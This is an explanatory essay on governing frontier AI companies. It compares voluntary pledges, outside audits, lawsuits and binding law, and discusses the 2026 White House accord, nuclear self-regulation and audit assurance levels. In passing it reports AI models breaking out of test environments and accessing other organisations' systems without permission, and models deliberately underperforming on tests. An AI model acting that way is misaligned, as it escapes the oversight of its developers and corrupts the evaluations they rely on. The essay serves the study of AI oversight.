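# Voluntary AI guidelines, outside audits, lawsuits and binding law: can anything short of enforceable rules govern AI companies?

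## Four ways to hold an AI company to a standard

AI governance covers the promises, checks, lawsuits and laws through which governments and the public try to influence how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. A model that can help an engineer find a security flaw and fix it can also help a thief find one. The developer usually knows much more than outsiders about how easily a thief could get that help.

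There are four ways to hold an AI company to a standard. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. An audit is an outsider's check of a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. A post hoc remedy is a lawsuit, fine or order that comes only after harm or a breach. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce by fine, order or ban. The last two overlap a little, since a fine under a binding rule also comes after the breach. But a binding rule sets out the company's duty in advance, and an authority can inspect for compliance before anyone gets hurt.

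Critics of the softer tools say that AI models change too fast, and are too opaque, for anything except binding rules to work.

### One promise, four tools

Suppose a frontier developer announces that its new model will not help with cyberattacks. Three months later, a user manages to get the model to write code that breaks into a hospital's records system.

If the announcement is only a voluntary commitment, the company sets the standard itself. It decides whether "help" includes explaining a known flaw to a student, or only writing attack code that works. Real companies made a similar promise to the White House in 2023, when they agreed to red-team their models, meaning that testers attack a model to bring out dangerous behaviour. Cyber capabilities were on the list of risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White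 House?* that the wording was often vague and that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, though it adds "independent auditors" and a promise to work against AI tools that hack "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

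Outsiders check a voluntary commitment mostly at the company's invitation. In May 2026, for example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US Commerce Department centre evaluate new models for cybersecurity and misuse risks before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). After the hospital break-in, the company may fix the model, apologise, or quietly narrow its promise. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes enforcement under self-regulation as dependent on reputation, contract and bilateral pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that companies revise such commitments unilaterally, and that the commitments give no institution the power to make a company change, delay or withdraw a model. Under soft law (guidelines, codes and standards that no authority can directly enforce), someone else, such as a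 standards body, does the drafting, but the rest stays much the same.

In an audit, someone outside the company checks its model. The auditor would send the model a few thousand requests for attack code, and would read the developer's own test records if the developer allowed it. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, so they never see those records. Ojewale, Vecchione and Raji (2024) found regulators, law firms, civil society groups, journalists, academics and consultancies all doing work called AI audit, but only some of it led to the results the auditors wanted. Somebody also has to choose the standard. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the White House accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor who finds a breach can report it, but independent evaluators today cannot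 stop anything, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

Under a post hoc remedy, the hospital sues the developer after the break-in, and a court decides what the developer should have done. In a negligence case, the court judges whether the developer took reasonable care. The hospital's lawyers check the developer's conduct by demanding documents and questioning staff under oath. If the hospital wins, the developer pays damages. To win, the hospital normally has to show that the model's help caused the break-in and that a competent attacker would not have managed it without that help.

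Under a binding rule, a legislature or regulator writes the duty before the model comes out. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists the powers a supervisory authority might hold: to request information, investigate on site, require audits, impose fines and, for the worst violations, deny access to the market. A breach is harder to define. Nobody can build a model that no user will ever trick, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators therefore struggle to justify harsh penalties for isolated failures. In practice the duty weakens to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute obligation. So the hospital break-in might not violate the rule, but releasing the model without testing whether it writes attack code probably would.

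The wording of a rule also affects how easily an inspector can check compliance. It is much easier to establish whether a company ran a prescribed set of hacking tests before release than whether it took "appropriate measures against misuse". *From Principles to Rules* (2024) draws the same general contrast between specific rules and broad principles, but acknowledges that companies may follow the letter of a specific rule without serving its purpose, or exploit its loopholes.

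### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the critics' claim is that only enforceable law works. In 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether AI accountability practices can have meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues answer "no" in *Against AI Half Measures*, arguing that legal standards and enforceable thresholds are themselves the meaningful accountability practices because they give organisations an incentive to behave accountably. They regard audits and assessments as necessary, but say that industry has routinely turned them into managerial box-checking.

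The weak form of the claim is that the other tools work only with law behind them. The same essay also makes this weaker claim, arguing that half measures provide only a "veneer of accountability" unless they are part of a broader strategy. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023) had earlier written in *Comments of the Cordell Institute on AI Accountability* that substantive consumer protection principles could "invigorate and strengthen" audits and certifications. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

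If a legally required audit caught something that a regulator alone would have missed, that would be evidence against the strong version of the claim but not the weak one. If a company kept an expensive promise that no law backed, that would be evidence against both. Clear cases of such promises are hard to find. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments agreed to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force, so even they made their promises with a possible law in view.

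Lawsuits are hard to class as an alternative to enforceable rules, because a court order is enforceable law. Hartzog and colleagues include liability and private lawsuits among the remedies they favour. Anyone who claims that lawsuits fail too needs a separate argument, namely that damages arrive too late or that victims cannot prove their case.

### Secrecy and the technology itself

Opacity, the difficulty of knowing how a model works or what its developer does, has two sources that need different remedies. One is secrecy. Suppose the developer in the example ran its own tests, saw the model produce working attack code in 3 attempts out of 100, and told nobody. A contract, a court or a statute could force it to disclose that result. The other source is the technology itself. The developer may not know whether some phrasing it never tried would get the model to produce the same code, and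 an inspector could not find out by reading the developer's files.

Authors disagree about how much weight to give technical opacity and secrecy. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats opacity as intrinsic to the mathematical complexity of large models and "not merely a product of secrecy". *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, separates inherent from strategic opacity and takes both seriously. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the law professors Cofone and Strandburg think people often overstate the technical kind, since a company can disclose a system's main design choices, its error rates and the characteristics of its training data even if no one can fully explain the system. They also warn against taking trade secrecy claims at face value, because a company can use them to hide poor work.

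Cofone and Strandburg's leading examples are systems that screen job applicants or borrowers, where an error rate is fairly natural to measure. Cyber misuse is harder to measure because attackers keep inventing new requests, so last month's failure rate may not describe this month's. Still, their argument partly applies. They recommend tailoring disclosure to the audience, and a developer could do this by giving an auditor the exact requests that defeated its safeguards and giving the public only the failure rate.

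This distinction matters to the critics' case. A legal power to compel disclosure gives binding rules a real advantage over promises if secrecy is the main obstacle. But if the obstacle is the technology itself, a regulator's inspectors face the same opacity as a private auditor, and it is a problem for all four tools.

### When a self-interested company complies

How much does each tool change what a company has reason to do? Take a company that cares about nothing except money. It complies with a standard when

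c < pF + qR

Here *c* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that someone with legal power finds and punishes a breach, and *F* is the penalty. The chance that customers or the public learn of the breach is *q*, and the resulting loss is *R*. The left side is what the company saves by cheating, and the right side is what it should expect to lose. The two expected losses can be added even if punishment and publicity tend to occur together.

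*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to data protection in India. A firm complies when *k* < *ρ*(*F* + *L*), where *k* is the annual cost of complying, *F* is the fine, *L* is the reputational loss and *ρ* is the joint probability that a breach occurs and that the authorities detect and sanction it. The paper's illustrative values are 10 crore rupees for *k* (a crore is ten million), 250 crore for *F*, 100 crore for *L* and 0.15 for *ρ*. The expected cost of not complying is then 52.5 crore, so the firm complies, and it would do so at any *ρ* above 0.029. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That follows when fines are much larger than compliance costs, as they are in this example.

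However, comparing the four tools requires two separate probabilities, *p* and *q*, because a single probability ties the reputational loss to an official sanction. No official can sanction a company for breaching a voluntary commitment, but customers can still read about the breach in a newspaper.

Each tool pulls on different terms:

- A voluntary commitment adds no *F*. It can raise *R*, because customers who relied on a promise have more reason to leave when the company breaks it, but it does little for *q* unless someone is watching.
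- An audit raises *q* if the auditor publishes, and *p* if the report goes to an authority that can act on it. A confidential report to management may raise neither.
- A post hoc remedy supplies an *F* in the form of damages, with a *p* that depends on whether victims can trace the harm and prove it. A public trial also raises *q*.
- A binding rule sets *F* directly and raises *p* through inspection.

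A rule that applies to everyone can also lower *c*, because part of the cost of being careful is losing business to less careful rivals. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* predicts that such competition will become a "race to the bottom" without enforceable, uniform standards.

The following figures for the cyberattack promise are all invented. Testing the model, adding safeguards and delaying the release cost the developer $40 million. If the public learns that the developer skipped this work, the developer loses $200 million in business. With nobody checking, the chance that the public finds out is 10 per cent.

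| Arrangement | c | pF | qR | Expected loss from cheating | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | 40 | 0 | 0.10 × 200 = 20 | 20 | No |
| Promise and published audit | 45 | 0 | 0.40 × 200 = 80 | 80 | Yes |
| Promise and risk of lawsuits | 40 | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | 0.10 × 200 = 20 | 35 | No |
| Binding rule, small fine | 40 | 0.50 × 10 = 5 | 0.10 × 200 = 20 | 25 | No |
| Binding rule, large fine | 40 | 0.50 × 100 = 50 | 0.10 × 200 = 20 | 70 | Yes |
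| Binding rule, large fine, weak regulator | 40 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.10 × 200 = 20 | 30 | No |

A small fine by itself gives the company little reason to comply, even though it is legally enforceable. It adds 5 to the expected loss, while the fear of losing customers adds 20 even with nobody checking, and 80 once an auditor publishes. If punishment were certain, the fine would still add only 10. But if the regulator announces every penalty, *q* rises to at least 0.50, the expected loss from customers leaving is 100, and the company complies, mainly because customers would learn what happened.

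With the large fine, whether the company complies depends on detection. It complies only if *p* exceeds (*c* − *qR*)/*F*, which is (40 − 20)/100, or 20 per cent. Under the same statute, the company would therefore comply if the regulator caught half of all breaches, but not if it caught a tenth.

The value of 200 for *R* may be too high, though. The victim of the cyberattack is a hospital, which may never have bought anything from the developer. The paying customers lost nothing, and some of them may prefer a model that refuses less. *R* could therefore be far smaller for harms to strangers than for, say, a leak of customers' own data. If *R* is 50, the expected loss is only 20 even with a published audit, and the company cheats.

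### Conscience, staff and the power to block

Real companies are less calculating than the formula assumes. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which builds a much more elaborate model on a similar assumption of rational providers, acknowledges that real providers may be risk-averse, imperfectly rational or coordinating with each other. A cautious board might comply at an expected loss of 35 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of paying 300. The formula also assumes that money buys compliance, but a developer can spend the full 40 in good faith and still ship a model that writes the attack code.

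Some people keep a promise because they made it, or because they do not want to help someone attack a hospital. The formula leaves out this kind of conscience. It also largely leaves out pressure from staff, although a company that fears losing its researchers could count part of that loss in *R*. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples from September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing there, stayed and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Such warnings can embarrass an employer and inform outsiders, but they give no one the authority to halt a release. The people who give them may also leave. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites the departures from OpenAI in 2024 and notes that no external mechanism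 takes over when a company's internal safety governance fails.

The largest omission is the power to block. Every term on the right-hand side of the condition is a loss that a company can choose to accept, but an authority that must approve a model before release can refuse. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares this with drug regulation, where even a profitable firm behaves well in front of the regulator because its future income depends on approval for its next products. Frontier developers would be in the same position, since newer models overtake theirs every year. That lost income could be counted under *F*, but a refusal also comes before the harm, so it can prevent damage larger than anything the company could pay for. To do this, the authority must recognise the danger in time and know that the model it examined is the one the company later runs. *Certified Safe* describes detecting a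 covert swap as a deep challenge, given the current state of the art.

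## The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments mostly accept that a promise cannot block a dangerous model. But they argue that while the technology is this new, governments would write worse standards than companies would and take longer to correct them. Mueller and Yoo (2025) make this case in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They call private standards a "second-best" approach and warn against what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy, which is to reject an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They think it is fairer to compare the standards companies actually adopt with the regulation governments actually write.

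The Trump administration takes a similar position. At the launch of the White House accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

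The accord asks each company to set up four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developer wants, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
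2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve. They noted that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they committed to the steps whether or not any law requires them.

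Trump told reporters that the safety accord he signed with six AI companies was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord gave no dates. The White House published some on 3 December 2026, after the companies met its AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board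 committee to review compliance. (The list names SpaceX where the accord has xAI.)

The auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company that hires an auditor on December 31 has kept its promise even if the first report takes two years. The board meeting is only a goal, and a company that misses any of these dates faces no penalty. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish it.

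### Who knows enough to write the standard

Developers usually see a new kind of failure before anyone else. The accord's clause on hacking covers one such failure. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got beyond their test environments. An official drafting rules a few years earlier would probably have worried much more about people using models to hack than about models hacking by themselves during a safety test.

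Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments could hire enough AI experts. Private companies pay people with new doctorates in AI salaries of up to $800,000. Expertise in one use of AI also transfers poorly to another, so a few generalists at an agency could not cover both medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

This argument supports having company engineers help design the tests much more strongly than it supports letting companies decide what counts as passing. In the earlier example, a developer's model produced working attack code in 3 attempts out of 100. Engineers know best how to measure that rate, but whether it is acceptable also depends on how much risk a hospital should have to bear, and engineers have no special knowledge of that. Mueller and Yoo make the related point that a bias benchmark contains a judgement about how much discrimination is tolerable, which is why they want civil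 society groups involved in writing standards.

### How early law can fix the wrong standard

Everyone must follow a binding technical rule, even if it turns out to be a mistake. Mueller and Yoo's examples come mostly from the history of computing. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages. Researchers found serious security flaws, few people adopted it, and the government gave up within a few years. Because adoption was voluntary, the mistake did fairly little harm.

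Another example is the contest in the 1980s over how computer networks should communicate. Many governments backed OSI, which an international standards body had planned in advance. Engineers at the rival Internet Engineering Task Force preferred to approve a standard only after seeing it work, under the motto "rough consensus and running code". OSI proved too complicated, and the engineers' protocols now run the internet. This is evidence against standardising too early, whoever does it, since OSI was designed at a standards body and a premature private standard could fail in the same way.

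European officials spent over a year drafting the EU's AI Act, assuming that each AI system would serve a particular purpose. Then ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of tasks, reached 100 million users in two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft.

The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used 10²⁶. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing. DeepSeek's published figures make it possible to estimate how much less. The model underneath R1 uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, or word fragment, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard approximation is six operations per parameter per token:

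6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Models can also now give better answers by computing for longer when they respond to a question, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

The thresholds became outdated, but both laws allowed for updates. Mueller and Yoo reply that the formal update process takes time. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

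Lawmakers probably chose such a crude measure because specific rules are easier to check. Voluntary commitments can use looser language. The pledges in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covered models "overall more powerful" than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. That wording would have covered a model like R1 if a signatory had trained it, however little the training cost. But it would be a poor basis for a fine, because reasonable people could disagree about which of two models is more powerful overall.

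Regulators could instead set a target and leave the method to the company, as they do with limits on air pollution. Mueller and Yoo think this rarely suits AI, because many of its risks have no measure comparable to a pollutant's concentration in parts per million. A vague target with a penalty attached is especially hard on small firms, which cannot afford specialists to work out how to comply.

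### How fast a promise can change

The administration and the companies took 65 days to go from the accord to a list of dates. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it was adopted more than three years later, in June 2024. A company can revise its own safety policy even faster, in weeks if its leaders agree.

This comparison is too favorable to the accord, because the slow work of writing detailed standards has barely started. Private standards bodies are often slow at this too, because they usually seek consensus among many participants. Mueller and Yoo admit that this brings back some of the delays they dislike in government. The European standards bodies that agreed to write technical standards for the AI Act missed their 2025 deadline. A small group of companies can move much faster by leaving other people out.

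The flexibility that lets a company strengthen a promise quickly also lets it weaken one just as quickly, and the record of earlier pledges shows that companies often do. Defenders of voluntary commitments have to accept this, though they can argue that a company that finds a test useless should be able to drop it without waiting for a legislature. But outsiders then need some way to tell whether the company dropped the test because it was useless or because it was expensive.

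### From shared practice to law

Some defenders see voluntary commitments as the first draft of a law. The 2023 pledges were, according to their text, "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and the accord's clause on codification reflects the same idea. Companies try different controls, see which ones work, and settle on a common practice that a legislature can then require of everyone. By then, lawmakers know what the controls cost and whether companies can carry them out. Mueller and Yoo give a small example of how hard it is to predict which approach will prevail. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the standard way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed.

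Private standards can also affect legal liability without a new statute. In a negligence case, a court may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care.

The accord's structure has a precedent in corporate accounting. Internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board audit committee were common in large American companies before the law required all of them. The New York Stock Exchange made independent audit committees a condition of listing in 1978, and Congress wrote stricter requirements into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This supports the claim that good practice can become law. But Congress acted only after Enron and WorldCom had collapsed in accounting scandals, even though both had an outside auditor and an audit committee.

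Voluntary practices can develop into good law only if someone also compares their results. If six companies each try a different method of keeping models from hacking out of a test environment, and each company's auditor reports only to that company's board, Congress will learn little about which method works best.

### Why a company would follow a standard it could ignore

Some standards need little enforcement because ignoring them would hurt a company's sales. A phone maker that ignored Wi-Fi, for example, would have trouble selling phones. Safety standards are different, because a developer can skip an expensive test and its product will still work. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards on bias have a similar problem, since following them might not help a company's profits in the short term.

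Voluntary commitments rely on pressures other than binding rules. A company that ignores a respected standard risks a public backlash and a lawsuit, and if many companies ignore it, the government may impose stricter rules. Supporters think this threat of regulation is one of the most effective tools a government has. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive the public, so a developer that announced an audit and never commissioned one could face a case, though one that commissioned a shallow audit and described it accurately probably would not.

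How well do such pressures work when the stakes are high? The US nuclear industry has tested them for more than four decades.

### How the nuclear industry policed itself

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there caught the problem in time, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned what the incident had shown.

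After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities with nuclear plants believed that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them. By the end of that year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the classic study of INPO, describes the utilities' shared risk.

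A shared reputation is not enough to make a company careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a utility can save $30 million by skimping on maintenance, which raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that utility $2 billion and 50 other utilities $200 million each. Skimping adds $20 million to the careless utility's expected losses, which is less than it saves, so it skimps. It adds $100 million to the other utilities' combined expected losses. Because their reputations are tied to the careless utility's, they have a good reason to pay for inspections and to punish it.

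INPO wrote common criteria for running a plant and, roughly every two years, sent a team to each site for about two weeks to grade it. The team included experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who could recognize a badly run control room. INPO presented the grades at a closed annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, where an executive with a poor grade had to face people whose companies his plant was endangering.

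The utilities' mutual insurer also required INPO membership and considered the grades when it set premiums. Federal law helped give the utilities a stake in one another's safety. Since the 1970s, it has required every reactor operator to contribute to compensation if an accident at any plant causes damage beyond a set amount.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations kept its plant reports from the public, but rival executives and an insurer knew the grades. The reports therefore gave companies more to lose than confidential reports usually do.

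Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed until the regulator acted. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that much of INPO's authority came from the commission's backing.

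The industry's record did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, since the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Both INPO and the commission missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten nearly all the way through the steel lid on the reactor vessel.

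The chemical industry tried something similar, with weaker enforcement, when it launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme had no outside inspections or real penalties when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members.

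### Which of these conditions AI meets

AI companies partly share a reputation. Three of the signatories had disclosed that their models got out of test environments, and all six signed a promise to prevent such incidents. But a disaster at one developer could also help its competitors. A hospital that loses faith in one AI model can switch to another within days, an option Pennsylvania households did not have with their utility's reactor in 1979. In the example above, if each rival lost $200 million from tighter regulation but gained $300 million from new customers, it would have no financial reason to police the careless company. A catastrophe bad enough to threaten the whole industry would restore that reason, but the industry might not get a warning as mild as Three Mile Island, which killed nobody.

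Peer inspection hardly exists in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, which shows that rivals can do it. But they tested from outside, by sending the models requests, while an INPO team walks around the plant, watches the operators and reads the maintenance records. AI developers have much stronger reasons than the utilities had to keep competitors away from their methods. The accord uses a hired auditor instead, which protects trade secrets but loses the pressure of facing one's peers.

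The accord does not involve insurance, so none of its four layers makes a company's cover or premiums depend on an auditor's findings.

The weakest condition may be the backing of a regulator. Every American reactor needs a licence, and the commission can order it to close, but no American statute requires a licence for a frontier model. Mueller and Yoo's argument doesn't depend on a regulator that strong, but it does depend on companies believing that bad behaviour will bring stricter rules. Trump's remark that companies should police themselves and the vice president's stated preference for working with them make this threat less credible. The clause on codification strengthens it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as weighing whether to turn the framework into binding regulation.

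### The objection that companies define their own oversight

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler similarly complains that the companies set the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favorable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

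Defenders of the accord can point to the several levels of auditing and control that Zuckerberg, speaking at the White House, said the companies had agreed to. He also stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. An outside auditor and independent directors look at the work of the engineers who build a model, so those engineers do not have the final word on it.

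Mueller and Yoo defend private standards more broadly by arguing that companies also have a lot of influence over public rules. They cite a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. Moving the drafting to an agency would not remove that influence, and it might even help the largest companies, which can afford to follow every consultation.

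This is a reasonable defence of private standards in general, but it fits the accord poorly. Mueller and Yoo recommend a process open to academics and civil society groups as well as companies, whereas only the companies take part in the accord's regular meetings on standards. Mueller and Yoo even worry that ordinary consensus rules are too weak, because if civil society groups made up 15 per cent of a standards body, the other 85 per cent could hear their objections, try to resolve them and then go ahead anyway. They would therefore require consensus within each group.

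The accord also leaves the content of the standards very open. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer designs its safeguards to stop half of all requests for attack code, and they stop half, they are operating as intended. An auditor could object that half is too low, but the accord doesn't set a higher figure. The minimum standards due in January may not set one either, because they are internal to each company. The nuclear utilities also wrote their own rules, but they wrote them together, and no utility could lower the standard for its own plant.

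## The case for independent audits

Supporters of independent audits want auditors to do much more than check whether a company's safeguards work as intended. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal, would have outside experts verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to confidential information. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Several other contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would probably get more work if audits became common.

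### Why publicity and public agencies fall short

In the earlier example, a developer's model produced working attack code in 3 attempts out of 100. Suppose the developer then improves its safeguards and wants to convince a hospital that the problem is gone. It could publish the requests that used to succeed and explain how it now blocks them, but attackers would read that too. If it publishes only a new failure rate, the hospital has to trust the developer. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can read the requests, run them again and publish only the conclusion. Companies already share secrets on similar terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, whom they pay to break into their computers and report how.

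Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less useful over time. A developer may keep its most dangerous models for its own staff, or sell versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers, and testing the public product reveals little about those. Some models may also deliberately perform badly on tests. Yet at the end of 2025 most outside testers had only black-box access, the same as any customer. The few with better access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer had a lot of influence over when they tested, what they tested and what they published.

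A government agency could demand the same records that an auditor would. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues, like Mueller and Yoo, doubt that governments can hire enough specialists, and think agencies would adapt too slowly to new models. They also prefer not to give one institution so much power over AI oversight.

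Private auditors' main advantage over government inspectors is probably that they can start sooner, since they can hire at market salaries without waiting for a budget or a change in civil service rules. The staffing argument is weaker, because a legislature could pay inspectors more and private auditors recruit from the same small pool of experts.

Audits could also help careful developers compete. Without them, a careless company can advertise the same safety as a careful one and spend much less on it. If an audit shows which company is careful, hospitals can buy from that company and insurers can charge it less. A customer who relied on a good audit could also use it in court as evidence of reasonable care. Like the fear of losing customers, these incentives work best for risks that buyers themselves face.

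### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four groups:

- **Misuse:** someone uses a model to attack a computer network, commit fraud or develop a weapon.
- **Unintended behaviour:** a model does something harmful that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files.
- **Information security:** a thief copies a model or customers' data, or someone sabotages a model.
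- **Social effects:** users become addicted to a model or emotionally dependent on it, or it makes self-harm easier.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. The list leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, because these are hard to trace to one company's decisions. It is still broader than California's and New York's frontier AI laws, which Brundage and colleagues find do not cover the social effects at all.

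For each risk, the auditor's job is to verify the company's claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A developer might truthfully say it ran 10,000 tests for cyber misuse. An auditor who only verified claims would count the tests and approve the statement, even if every test was easy.

Auditors would examine the whole company because a model can pass every test while the company remains dangerous. The developer may be using a more capable model internally that no outsider has tested. Its security may be so poor that a criminal could copy the model and remove the safeguards. Or its safety team may have found the attack code problem and lost an argument with executives who wanted to launch on time. Auditors would therefore need to interview staff, read records of how executives made decisions, and see how the company divides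 its computing power, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run, as well as test the model.

Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within weeks.

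### Four levels of assurance

Audits can range from a week of testing to a long investigation of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit report include an AI Assurance Level (AAL) from 1 to 4. The level indicates how much the auditors verified for themselves. It does not measure safety, so a dangerous company's audit could have a high AAL and very critical findings.

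| Level | What the auditors do | What readers still take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examine a particular system, with some confidential information | That the company's information is accurate and complete, and that no serious risk lies elsewhere in the company | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information and assess risks across the company | Those company statements that the auditors could not check | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
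| AAL-3 | Verify more for themselves, across the company's systems and processes | That the company is not carrying out a serious and well-hidden deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verify enough to rule out any deception that would change the conclusions | Very little that matters | Not yet feasible |

For the developer with the attack code problem, auditors at AAL-1 might test the model and read the test records the company gave them, trusting that the records were complete. At AAL-2, they might also interview the engineers who ran the tests and compare their accounts with the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. An engineer might then mention tests missing from the file, but if everyone involved had agreed to hide those tests, the auditors could easily miss them. At AAL-4, the auditors would have to establish for themselves that no hidden tests existed and that the model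 they examined was the one customers were using, and nobody has a reliable way to do that yet.

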